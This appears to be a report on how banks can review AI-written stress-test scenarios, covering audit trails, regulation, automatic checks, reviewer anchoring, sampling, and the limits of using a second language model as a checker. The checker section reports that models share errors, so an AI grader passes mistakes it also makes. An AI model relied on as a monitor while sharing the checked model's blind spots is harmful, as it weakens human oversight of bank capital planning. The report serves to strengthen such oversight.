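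After approval, the bank has to store the exact text and numbers, because rerunning the same prompt produces different scenarios, as Soleimani's repeated runs showed. An auditor who reran the port-strike prompt a year later might get a fire at a container terminal and a smaller fall in growth. The auditor couldn't tell whether the difference came from chance, an update to the model or someone tampering with the file. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by then.

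The stored file should include everything that affects the result:

- the narrative, the levels and the stated changes
- the baseline, with its date
- the prompt, the template, any news headlines, and the model's version and settings
- the raw draft, the edit log, and the challenger's objections with the replies
- the version of the loss calculation and its assumptions.

The loss assumptions belong there because they can affect the result about as much as the prompt does. The bank can also calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. Before estimating losses, the software recalculates the fingerprint and stops if it differs from the approved one. This check detects changes made after approval but not errors already in the approved version.

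A frozen scenario can also become milder without anyone editing it. Suppose forecasters cut the baseline for growth from 1.5% to 0.5%. The frozen level of −2.5% is now 3.0 points below the baseline instead of 4.0, so the shock is smaller. The bank can keep the level, or it can keep the 4.0-point shock by lowering the level to −3.5%. Either choice may be reasonable, but someone has to make it, and a changed scenario needs a new version number.

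The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Under the 2026 version, the timing can depend on the model's purpose, changes to the model and other practical limits. Scheduled reviews are a useful backstop for scenarios, but a new forecast, a change in the portfolio or a real port strike should also trigger a review. Some shared collections of scenarios are already published in dated editions. The Financial Stability Board describes a British library of severe but plausible disruptions, maintained by a group of public authorities and private firms. The library's 2026 edition added an attack in which criminals use AI to create false staff accounts at a financial institution. Firms use the library to test whether they can keep operating rather than to estimate investment losses, but scenarios for either purpose need updating.

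Edit logs can also help a bank assess its reviewers. In its advice on AI agents, the FSB suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also suggests investigating cases where people override the agent so often that the agent itself may be at fault. Neither pattern proves there is a problem, since a reviewer who changes nothing in 50 scenarios may be inattentive or may have received 50 good drafts. The bank can find out only by having someone else examine a sample.

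### A documented pipeline from NIST and Carnegie Mellon

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) is a rare public account of staged review, though from outside stress testing. It describes how researchers at the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University used a language model to write 107 financial-services scenarios for testing AI systems rather than estimating losses. Each scenario describes people using an AI tool, for example to monitor cryptocurrency transactions, and gives testers an objective for finding the tool's weaknesses. The scenarios have no economic baseline or shocks, so the study is relevant to how a bank organises review but not to whether reviewers can spot a wrong interest rate.

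The researchers first spoke to 17 specialists from the US financial sector, including people at some of the country's largest institutions. The specialists described uses of AI that mattered to their organisations, and the researchers took six as starting points, among them cyber defence, credit memos and suspicious activity reports. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then expanded them into scenarios in three steps.

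The process began with only a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario. Reviewers checked that every scenario was distinct and realistic. From the approved descriptions, the model generated the users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and performance metrics, and the reviewers checked these for accuracy and completeness. After that, the model wrote the full narratives and test objectives, which went through another check.

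This order saves work because reviewers can reject a bad idea while it is still one sentence long. A bank could do the same by approving the event and its causes first, then the numbers, and then the full narrative. Reviewers could then object to the port strike before anyone had spent an hour on its effect on inflation.

Two members of the research team checked all the scenarios. Their team had developed the process, so they would not have met a strict standard of independence. The team later sought more financial-sector specialists for a final review, with help from the US Treasury, but the paper doesn't describe what these specialists found. Its account of the process also omits how many scenarios the reviewers edited or rejected, how long they took and how often the two disagreed. Without these figures, readers can't tell how many errors the three checks caught.

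When the output was inconsistent, the team adjusted the prompts. This can stop a fault from recurring, but a new prompt also produces new text, so a scenario that someone has already read may change. A bank that corrects its prompts has to review the regenerated scenarios again. The pipeline limits this problem by using approved titles and descriptions as fixed inputs to the next step.

The study also shows why a reviewer needs a list to notice omissions. Choong and colleagues had a NIST list of risk categories to check the scenarios against, but they found no comparable list of benefits and acknowledge that this made completeness hard to ensure. A reviewer of the port-strike scenario would have the same difficulty without a list of the ways a recession can affect a bank, such as through loan defaults, bond prices and depositor withdrawals.

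The team also developed a rubric, a set of questions for judging whether a scenario is ready to use. Its eight categories cover:

- the clarity of the use case
- the completeness of the narrative
- the quality of the test objective
- assumptions about attackers
- missing perspectives
- positive and negative impacts
- measures of success
- risks that are easy to overlook.

The researchers have yet to test the rubric formally with specialists, and they haven't decided whether some categories should count more than others. The published table of questions contains an apparent copying error. In the category for the quality of the test objective, it repeats two questions about the title and description and has none about the objective. A team using the table as printed would therefore skip one of the eight categories.

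The rubric would help a bank judge whether a scenario is clear and complete. The bank would have to add questions about whether an economic shock is plausible, whether the numbers are consistent with each other and how severe the event is.

### What the rules require

US model-risk guidance now excludes the kind of AI that would write these scenarios. Under the 2011 guidance, a method with partly or wholly qualitative inputs could count as a model if its output was quantitative, so a language model that turns a written prompt into growth and inflation figures could arguably have qualified. The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

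The new guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind done in spreadsheets. In the port-strike example, it covers the statistical model that estimates loan defaults from a 4-point drop in growth, but not the language model that generated the drop, and probably not the spreadsheet that subtracts the baseline. Several of the errors in Soleimani's study arose in the parts that the guidance doesn't cover.

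Regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools that the guidance leaves out. Even within its scope, the Federal Reserve guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC also announced in the bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

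The Bank of England's SS1/23 principles define a model more broadly, allowing both inputs and outputs to be qualitative, which makes it easier to treat a scenario generator as a model. The principles took effect in May 2024 and replaced a narrower set written for stress-test models. They apply to banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. These banks must classify models by risk, have them independently validated and make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework.

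The Bank has so far preferred to apply general rules of this kind to AI. regalert.today's summary of its response to the government, *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (2026), describes the approach as building on model-risk principles that don't depend on the technology. A parliamentary committee had called the Bank's stance "wait and see". Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in her letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

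Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. In finance, the high-risk uses the Act lists are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

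Writing scenarios to stress-test a bank's portfolio isn't on that list, so Article 14 would not normally apply. The Act's preamble supports this reading, because it excludes AI systems that EU law provides for calculating banks' capital requirements. Article 14 could apply if a bank used the same system to decide whether individual customers get loans. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The date makes little difference to scenario generation, because it falls outside the high-risk class.

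Unlike the US regulators, the Monetary Authority of Singapore explicitly included generative AI and AI agents in the guidelines it proposed in November 2025. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each one by its impact, complexity and how much they rely on it. Controls, including human oversight, would depend on that assessment. A tool that writes scenarios for capital planning would presumably need stricter controls than one that suggests ideas for a workshop.

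None of these texts sets out stages for reviewing a model-written scenario. The Financial Stability Board gives more practical detail on human oversight, but it offers its practices as options rather than a binding standard. A bank therefore has to design most of the procedure itself.

### Doubts about human-in-the-loop review

Human approval of every AI output has come under pressure as firms use AI more widely. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants saw strain on traditional validation and controls as generative and agentic AI moved into core processes. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

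In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) consultation paper describes human-in-the-loop review as one of several forms of oversight. In others, people step in only when a system reports low confidence, set limits on what it may do, or respond to alerts from other AI tools. The FSB holds that institutions and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

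The doubts are largely about speed and volume, and only volume is a serious problem for scenario review. Breeden was discussing AI agents that trade and make payments, often too fast for a person to approve each step. Stress testing is much slower. The Federal Reserve has time to collect public comments on its scenarios, and a bank that plans its capital once a year has time to have several people read them. But a language model can easily produce more scenarios than they can check.

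The amount of material to review may also grow. In the same speech, Breeden suggested that AI agents could combine many kinds of data to generate scenarios of how current conditions might go wrong, possibly using a simulated copy of the financial system. Central banks would then have to decide how much of their own AI-generated material people should read.

The FSB's criteria support keeping human approval for scenarios that affect capital. The FSB considers human-in-the-loop oversight suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim, and scenario approval fits that description well. Expert judgement also has to replace some of the performance data used for other AI systems.

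Accountability can't replace that work. An executive who answers for the stress test has a good reason to make sure someone checks it, but signing it off won't reveal the missing percentage point in the port-strike file. Approval is equally weak if the reviewer lacks the authority or the incentive to object. The FSB warns against such nominal, "tick-the-box" oversight, and experiments on people checking AI output suggest the risk is real.

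The FSB completed its work in October 2026, and the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* announced the final report. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval. Such triggers would also suit AI-generated scenarios. Choong and colleagues reached a similar position from their own pipeline, suggesting that better models might make the intermediate checks unnecessary but that human experts should remain at the beginning and the end.

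A bank could follow both suggestions by having people approve every template and every scenario it will use, while software screens the rest. Between those two approvals, a trigger would require another human review, for instance when an edit changes the estimated loss by more than 10%. In the port-strike example, the economist's higher interest rate raises the total loss by almost 40%, from €77 million to €107 million, so the edited scenario would go back to the challenger. The trigger would work only if the software calculated the loss from the new level of the interest rate. The economist forgot to update the stated change in the rate, so a calculation based on that change would still give a loss of €77 million.

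## Checking the narrative, the numbers and the model channels separately

In the port-strike file, the economist's edit left a sensible story next to one wrong number. A committee member could find the story convincing and approve it, and the bank would still understate its loss by €30 million. Reading the prose is not a reliable check on the numbers, because Soleimani found only a weak link between worse stories and worse figures.

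### How closely the numbers follow the story

The test used a classifier, a small language model that sorts texts into categories. It estimated the probability that the text described normal conditions, stress or a crisis, using only the narrative. The narrative score is half the probability of stress plus the probability of a crisis, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For the 2026 Canadian scenario, the probabilities were 3% for normal conditions, 58% for stress and 39% for a crisis, so the score was 0.29 + 0.39 = 0.68.

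Soleimani then correlated this score with the growth shock. A correlation near −1 would mean that more dramatic texts almost always come with deeper recessions, and one near 0 would mean that the two are barely related.

| Scenarios | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-luna, repeated | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Contained downturn | −0.26 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Severe downturn | +0.09 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
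| Systemic crisis | −0.05 | −0.07 | +0.08 |

In the main GPT run, growth shocks ranged from −1.5 to −7.5 percentage points, but the shock was only about 0.8 points deeper on average for the most dramatic narrative than for the mildest-sounding one. Removing the severity bands from the prompts didn't help, and the correlation between narrative tone and growth shock in that run was +0.01.

The one exception is the mildest level in the GPT runs. Growth shocks at that level differ so little from one another that even a strong link would be hard to see, a problem known as range restriction. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if the shocks varied as much as they do in the whole set:

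corrected r = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of all the growth shocks divided by the standard deviation within the level. For contained downturns, u is 5.8, and the correction changes −0.26 to −0.85. Soleimani concludes that the story and numbers are strongly linked at this level.

It is probably safer to treat −0.85 as a projection, because the correction assumes that the pattern within the level would continue across the full range of shocks, where the measured correlation is only −0.12. The repeat run also gives a weaker corrected correlation, −0.65. For severe and systemic scenarios, which make up 73% of the set, the corrected values range from −0.17 to +0.26. Llama's shocks vary almost as much within a level as overall, so its near-zero correlations hardly need correcting.

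The classifier may partly explain the weak link. It is a general-purpose tool that never rated any narrative as most likely normal, so all its scores fall between 0.45 and 0.99. Nobody has compared those scores with experts' judgements, and random errors in them would push the correlations towards zero. A human reader also has an advantage, at least in the Canadian case, because the narrative includes the fall in growth to −3.8% and in the policy rate to 1.25%. Soleimani collected no human severity ratings and says future work needs them.

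Such ratings are feasible. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of language models that forecast real events, had human raters and an AI judge use the same rubric to grade five qualities of each forecast, including whether the written reasoning supported the predicted probability. Raters could similarly grade whether a scenario's written reasoning supports its growth shock.

Forecasts written by people offer a rough comparison. Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2017), in *What's the Story?*, measured the tone of the Federal Reserve staff's internal forecasts by counting optimistic and pessimistic words. The numerical forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in tone between 1972 and 2009, and for 44% after 1991. A correlation of −0.12 corresponds to about 1.4% of the variation. The gap overstates the difference between people and models, because the staff forecasts covered booms as well as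 recessions and the calculation used several economic variables.

The same research shows that a loose link between the text and the numbers can be useful. After 1991, when the text was more optimistic, growth tended to be stronger than the staff's numerical forecast implied. That forecast alone explained 24% of the variation in growth over the next year, and adding the text's tone raised this to 34%. The journal version, *The power of narrative sentiment in economic forecasts* (2023), reports that the tone also predicted errors in private forecasts. The staff may have described some risks in the text that a single number couldn't express.

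No comparable evidence exists for model-written scenarios. In *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of AI-generated inflation forecasts, the model produced the numbers and the explanation together, and the explanation served to justify the numbers. A persuasive account of why inflation peaks in spring was therefore not independent evidence for the forecast. Reviewers should likewise look for support for a scenario's numbers outside its rationale.

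### Three channels from the scenario to the loss

A reviewer who checks a scenario's text and numbers separately still has to know how each affects the estimated loss. A model channel is one separately calculated route from the text or numbers to that estimate, and the prototype has three. In each channel, software simulates 20,000 possible paths of daily returns over 63 trading days, about one quarter. The main portfolio holds 60% US shares, 30% government bonds and 10% gold.

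The simulation needs an average daily return for each asset. It also needs a covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset's returns vary and how closely each pair moves together. Soleimani estimated one matrix from the calm years 2012–2019 and another from the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the pandemic crash of 2020 and the inflation shock of 2022. Each scenario gets a mixture of the two:

Σ = (1 − λ) × Σ(calm) + λ × Σ(crisis)

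The severity index λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. A higher value makes prices swing more and makes assets behave more as they do in a crisis. The channels then differ as follows:

| Channel | Average daily return | Covariance matrix | Average VaR multiple, GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volatility only | 0 | c² × Σ | 2.82 |
| Linear | m | Σ | 4.06 |
| Nonlinear | m + a × q | Σ | 4.06 |

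In the volatility-only channel, c is 1 plus one twentieth of any rise in inflation above the baseline. An inflation shock of +4 points raises c to 1.2, so price swings are 20% larger. Growth and interest rates have no direct effect here, although both help determine λ.

The linear channel adds a downward or upward push to each asset's return:

m = (k ÷ 63) × (b₁ × growth shock ÷ s₁ + b₂ × inflation shock ÷ s₂ − b₃ × interest-rate shock ÷ s₃)

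Each b measures how strongly the asset responds to one of three market factors, which roughly represent shares, gold and bonds. Each s is the usual size of daily moves in shares, gold or bonds. The constant k sets the scale to match the assumed 3.5% fall in share prices for each point of lost growth. The push fades by 2% a day, so it halves after about 34 trading days.

The nonlinear channel is meant to isolate the effect of text and news. Its extra term q comes from squares and products of the shocks, so two large shocks together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The multiplier a equals 1 + 0.30λ, plus 0.03 if the prompt included profiles of similar countries, 0.03 if it included news and another 0.03 if it included both.

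The extra term was almost zero. It changed GPT's average VaR by 0.02% and lowered Llama's by about 0.5%, and it never contributed as much as 0.6%. The multiplier doesn't make the term much larger, because even its highest value in the main GPT run would have been about 1.3. For a single scenario, the effect is smaller than the simulation's random error, which Soleimani puts at up to 0.9% of the VaR.

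### How a change of wording can change the loss

A reviewer could easily conclude from the tiny nonlinear term that wording doesn't matter. Soleimani describes the linear channel as independent of text and the nonlinear channel as the only one through which text affects portfolio returns. This is correct for the average returns but not for the covariance matrix, because half of the severity index is the narrative score:

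λ = ½ × numerical score + ½ × narrative score

numerical score = (0.5g + 0.3p + 0.2r)^1.3

The value g rises from 0 to 1 as the growth shock deepens from −0.5 to −5 points, p as the inflation shock rises from +2 to +8 points, and r as the interest-rate shock rises from 0 to +5 points. Falling inflation and rate cuts count as zero.

All three channels use the mixed matrix, so the wording of the narrative affects all three loss estimates. Soleimani acknowledges later in the paper that the index draws on the narrative, but the description of the channels suggests otherwise.

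The Canadian scenario shows how much this could matter. Growth falls by 5.7 points, so g is 1. Inflation and interest rates also fall, so p and r are 0, and the numerical score is 0.5^1.3, or 0.41. With a narrative score of 0.68, λ is 0.54, and more than 60% of λ comes from the narrative score.

Suppose one editor finds the phrase "disorderly repricing" too colourful and rewrites the narrative in a calmer tone without changing any numbers, while another makes it more dramatic. The table uses the study's lowest and highest narrative scores for these two versions. It also assumes that the portfolio typically moves 0.5% a day in calm periods and 1.3% in a crisis. To keep the arithmetic simple, the linear figures include only the effect of growth on shares.

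| | Calmer wording | Original wording | More dramatic wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative score | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Severity index λ | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Typical daily move | 0.93% | 1.02% | 1.12% |
| VaR, volatility only | 12.2% | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| VaR, linear | 24.1% | 25.2% | 26.6% |

On a portfolio of €100 million, wording alone can change the linear VaR by up to €2.5 million, or about 10%. The calmer version lowers it by only about 4%, so it would not trigger a review that requires a 10% change. Nobody has tested how far a real edit moves the classifier's score, and most edits would probably move it much less than this. But people tend to regard wording changes as harmless, so a bank might exempt such edits from further checks.

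The wording also has the most influence in recessions with falling inflation and rate cuts, where that influence is least desirable. In these scenarios, the numerical score can't exceed 0.41 however deep the recession is, while the narrative score can approach 1. On average, GPT's systemic crises fit this pattern, with inflation slightly below the baseline and interest rates 0.7 points lower.

A bank can prevent this by calculating λ from the numbers alone. If it wants to keep the narrative score, it can record the score with the scenario and require a reason for any change. It can also test whether the text affects the loss by rewording a scenario without changing any numbers, then recalculating the loss with the same random draws. Any difference must come from the text. The bank should also check that its software reruns the classifier after an edit, because otherwise the loss depends on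 a draft that nobody approved.

### What the automatic checks found

The prototype has three automatic checks on the numbers. Their results for the two models were almost opposite:

| Check | What it looks for | GPT-5.6-luna | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility gate | Values out of range or in conflict with each other | 0.2% rejected | 11.4% rejected |
| Reconciliation | Stated change that differs from level minus baseline | No mismatches | Mismatch above 0.5 pp in 89.5% |
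| Dispersion | Growth shocks bunched together within a severity level | Spread of 0.25–0.60 pp | Spread of 1.8–2.9 pp |

The plausibility gate rejects growth above 10% or below −10%, inflation above 20% and interest rates outside −1% to 15%. It also rejects a deep recession that combines falling inflation with rate rises, unless the narrative gives a credible reason. Growth must be at least 0.5 points below the baseline. Drafts that pass these rules get a score from 0 to 5 for the substance of the rationale and the coherence of the numbers, and need at least 2.5.

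These limits are so wide that almost any competent draft will pass. The average scores, 4.66 for GPT and 4.51 for Llama, barely differed despite Llama's arithmetic errors. Soleimani calls the gate a guardrail for this reason and does not claim that an economist would find the accepted scenarios realistic.

The gate can also skew the set of scenarios it accepts. Llama's mildest accepted scenario was just past the 0.5-point minimum, which suggests that the rule removed milder scenarios from its output. GPT's mildest was at 1.5 points, so the rule had no such effect on it. Comparing the two models' average severity after screening therefore means comparing a trimmed set with a nearly complete one.

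The errors that reconciliation catches can be expensive. Suppose baseline growth is 1.8%, the scenario's level is −2.0%, and the model's stated change is −2.1 percentage points. All these values are well within the limits. But the true change is −2.0 − 1.8 = −3.8 points, so the stated change is 1.7 points too small, equal to Llama's median discrepancy. At 3.5% of share value per point, a bank that used the stated change would miss a loss of about 6% on its shares. In a portfolio that is 60% shares, that is 3.6% of the total, or €3.6 million on €100 million. The missed loss is almost three quarters of the main portfolio's ordinary VaR of 4.9%.

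The check shows that two numbers are inconsistent but not which one is wrong. If the change of −2.1 points is correct, the level should be −0.3%. A person has to decide, and the narrative can help, since mass layoffs fit −2.0% better than −0.3%. The tolerance should also be small, because even a gap of 0.5 points, the threshold in the table, is worth about 1% of the portfolio. Rounding in the Canadian scenario produced gaps of no more than 0.005 points.

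The dispersion check measures how much the growth shocks vary across a whole batch and warns when they cluster tightly around the severity that the prompt prescribes. The bands for the three severity levels are 2, 4 and 5 points wide. Shocks spread evenly across these bands would have standard deviations of about 0.6, 1.2 and 1.4 points. GPT's standard deviations were roughly 40% of those values, although the prompt instructed it not to default to the middle of the range.

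Llama did well on this check but failed reconciliation, while GPT reconciled but did poorly on this check. Soleimani notes that neither fault was visible in the narratives and recommends making both checks standard.

Software could also extract the figures in the narrative and compare them with the data fields, a check that would be easy to add. For instance, after the economist raised inflation in the port-strike scenario from 5% to 6%, the narrative might still have contained the old figure. The committee would then have debated a scenario with 5% inflation while the bank calculated losses using 6%.

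### Letting reviewers see the numbers first

Showing reviewers the numbers before the narrative may help if a fluent story makes weak numbers look better supported than they are. No published experiment seems to have tested this with financial scenarios. The nearest evidence comes from studies of anchoring.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read background information and then estimated a quantity. Some saw an anchor, a possibly misleading number, before the background, and others saw it afterwards. The anchor biased estimates more when it came first, even though people who saw it later had seen it more recently. On average, estimates moved 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came before the background, and 68% when it came after.

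This finding is a reason to avoid the simplest form of numbers-first review. A reviewer who first sees the model's growth figure of −3.8% will anchor on it. Reviewers would do better to write down their own estimates before seeing the model's numbers or prose.

Medical research supports that order. In an experiment on clinical images, *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they gave their own judgement before seeing it. The paper cites an earlier study with a similar result, and another in which requiring a prediction first improved overall accuracy only marginally. Scenario review may benefit less, because an imagined recession, unlike most medical images, has no correct reading.

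A theoretical result also supports protecting a reviewer's own estimate. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) models a person and an algorithm that choose together from a ranked list. If the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone, because the person adds no information and can only depart from the ranking by mistake. Few reviewers would defer so completely, but the result shows how a human check can reduce accuracy.

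For the port-strike scenario, the reviewer would start with one sentence about the event, the one-year horizon and the baseline. Suppose the reviewer writes down a growth shock of −2 points and then, before reading the narrative, learns that the model's figure is −4. The difference doesn't show which figure is right, but the reviewer can then check whether the narrative gives a reason for the extra two points.

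The method takes longer, and a reviewer's own guess about an unprecedented event may be poor. The guess can itself become an anchor and lead the reviewer to reject the unusual scenarios the bank wanted. A disagreement should therefore prompt a discussion, not an automatic correction towards the reviewer's number.

A bank with enough staff could separate the tasks completely. One person would rate the severity of the narrative with all figures removed, and another would rate the numbers without the story. If the ratings differed widely, the bank would look at the scenario more closely. Over time, the ratings would also provide the human evidence that Soleimani's correlation test lacks.

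### A second AI model as checker

Banks short of reviewers may use another language model to check the first one's work. A model can read hundreds of scenarios without tiring, but its check is only useful if it catches the first model's errors, and models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked some wrong answers as correct because it had made the same mistake.

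A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what shared errors do to a double check. Suppose two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r. The share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% get past both. Choosing a checker from a different model family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but 8.2% would still get past both.

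Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations among 15 open models, within and across families, using a method that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another method it rose slightly. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than a merely different one. The models judged short factual claims, which are much simpler than scenarios.

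The study also suggests a way to expose some errors without knowing the right answer. The bank can give the checker a claim and its opposite separately, for example that the interest-rate shock is larger than the baseline rate and that it is smaller. If the checker accepts both, it is wrong about at least one. This test misses the error when the checker accepts only the false claim, because its answers are then consistent.

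*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to document review, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 43% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different company's model raised the share to 57%. Two reviews by the outside model found 52%, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may be due more to the outside model being a better reviewer than to its being a different model.

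Both reviewers in the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. Around 70% of their objections matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults, but a person would have to sort through them. The outside models did better than the original one on the tutorials, which resemble scenario narratives more than code does. All the reviewers were poor at noticing missing material. The study's only economic task, identifying recessions, was so easy that every arrangement scored 100%.

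A different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with systems built specifically to make judgements and found that their errors were correlated too, so combining them gained little. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model's uncertainty to spot wrong answers to arithmetic word problems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, pairs of similar-sized models from different families scored between 0.63 and 0.88. The highest-scoring pairs combined a weak first model with a much more accurate checker.

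Agreement between models is especially weak evidence about severity. For 29 of the 30 templates, GPT and Llama usually gave the scenarios the same severity label, but both models had read the same prompt, which conveyed the intended severity. A checker that sees the template can likewise repeat the template's assumption about severity.

The bank should therefore give the second model the finished scenario without the template or the severity label. The model is probably most useful for finding contradictions in the narrative and missing consequences, such as the effect of a port closure on food prices. Ordinary software should do the subtraction, since it gets the correct answer every time.

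## How many scenarios a reviewer can check

Even if software does all the subtraction, people still have to read the scenarios for faulty economics. Soleimani's full set has 840 scenarios. At an assumed five minutes each, reading them takes 70 hours, or two full working weeks. An editor and an independent challenger who both read everything need 140 hours between them. Five minutes is probably too low for careful work. A reviewer who writes down an estimate before seeing the model's figures could easily need 15 minutes per scenario, or 210 hours.

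### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the expected number of missed errors:

missed errors = N × p × (1 − s)

Here N is the number of scenarios, p is the share that contain an error, and s is the detection rate, the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. This example sets p at 5% and s at 70% only to illustrate the method, because nobody has measured either one for scenario review. At those rates, 42 of the 840 scenarios contain an error, and one reviewer misses about 13 of them. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently misses 30% of those 13, which leaves about 4.

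The second result depends heavily on the second reviewer being independent of the first. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a scenario will probably assume it is sound and check it less carefully. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of the errors that the first one missed, instead of 70%, about 9 of the 13 get through. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, all 13 get through. The challenger should therefore record a verdict before opening the editor's log.

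Two reviewers can miss the same errors even when the second doesn't see the first's verdict, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier experiments in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports a similar pattern when people saw the same displays twice. For one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, versus the 6.8% expected by chance. Finding a shape in a picture is much simpler than judging a recession scenario, but two economists with the same training may well miss the same errors too. A second reviewer from another field, such as lending or law, might help more than another economist.

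Two independent lists of errors also let the bank estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 28, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first one's errors, so the 28 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 42. Together they found 38, so about 4 remain. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, because those errors rarely appear on either list.

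### Sampling where errors start

A bank that can't read all 840 scenarios might read 30, which takes two and a half hours. Many errors start in something that a group of scenarios shares, such as a template. Each of the 30 templates produces 28 scenarios, one for each combination of seven countries and four settings, and a mistake in the template can affect all of them. Reading one scenario from each template covers every template, whereas a random sample of 30 has about a 36% chance of missing a particular template, because each draw has about a 29 in 30 chance of missing it.

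However, a reviewer can read a faulty scenario without recognising the fault. A reviewer who recognises 70% of the faults they read would find the faulty template 70% of the time with the one-per-template sample, compared with about 51% with the random sample. The real rates may be much lower, since some template faults show only when a reviewer compares scenarios. Reading two from each template would allow some comparison and take five hours.

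The same sample can cover other shared inputs. An outdated baseline for one country affects 120 scenarios, so the reviewer should vary the country and setting from one template to the next. Each country then appears four or five times among the 30.

A reviewer can infer more about the other 27 scenarios from one GPT-5.6-luna scenario than from one Llama scenario. Soleimani treated each scenario's growth, inflation and interest rate as coordinates and measured the distances between scenarios. For GPT-5.6-luna, scenarios for different countries from the same template were about 1.6 points apart on average, while those for the same country from different templates were 2.9 to 3.7 points apart. One GPT scenario is therefore a reasonable guide to its template's numbers. Llama's scenarios from the same template were 2.7 to 3.1 points apart, so a reviewer would need to read more of them.

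Sampling catches few of the errors that occur at random. If 5% of scenarios contain such an error, a sample of 30 contains 1.5 of them on average, and about 40 of the 42 errors remain in the scenarios nobody read. A sample can help the bank decide whether to trust a template, but someone still has to read each scenario the bank will use.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The formula uses a fixed detection rate, but the rate may fall when errors become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

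Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar difference among professionals. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. About 1% of all the images the radiologists read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, and the radiologists knew the second was a study. Still, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected them.

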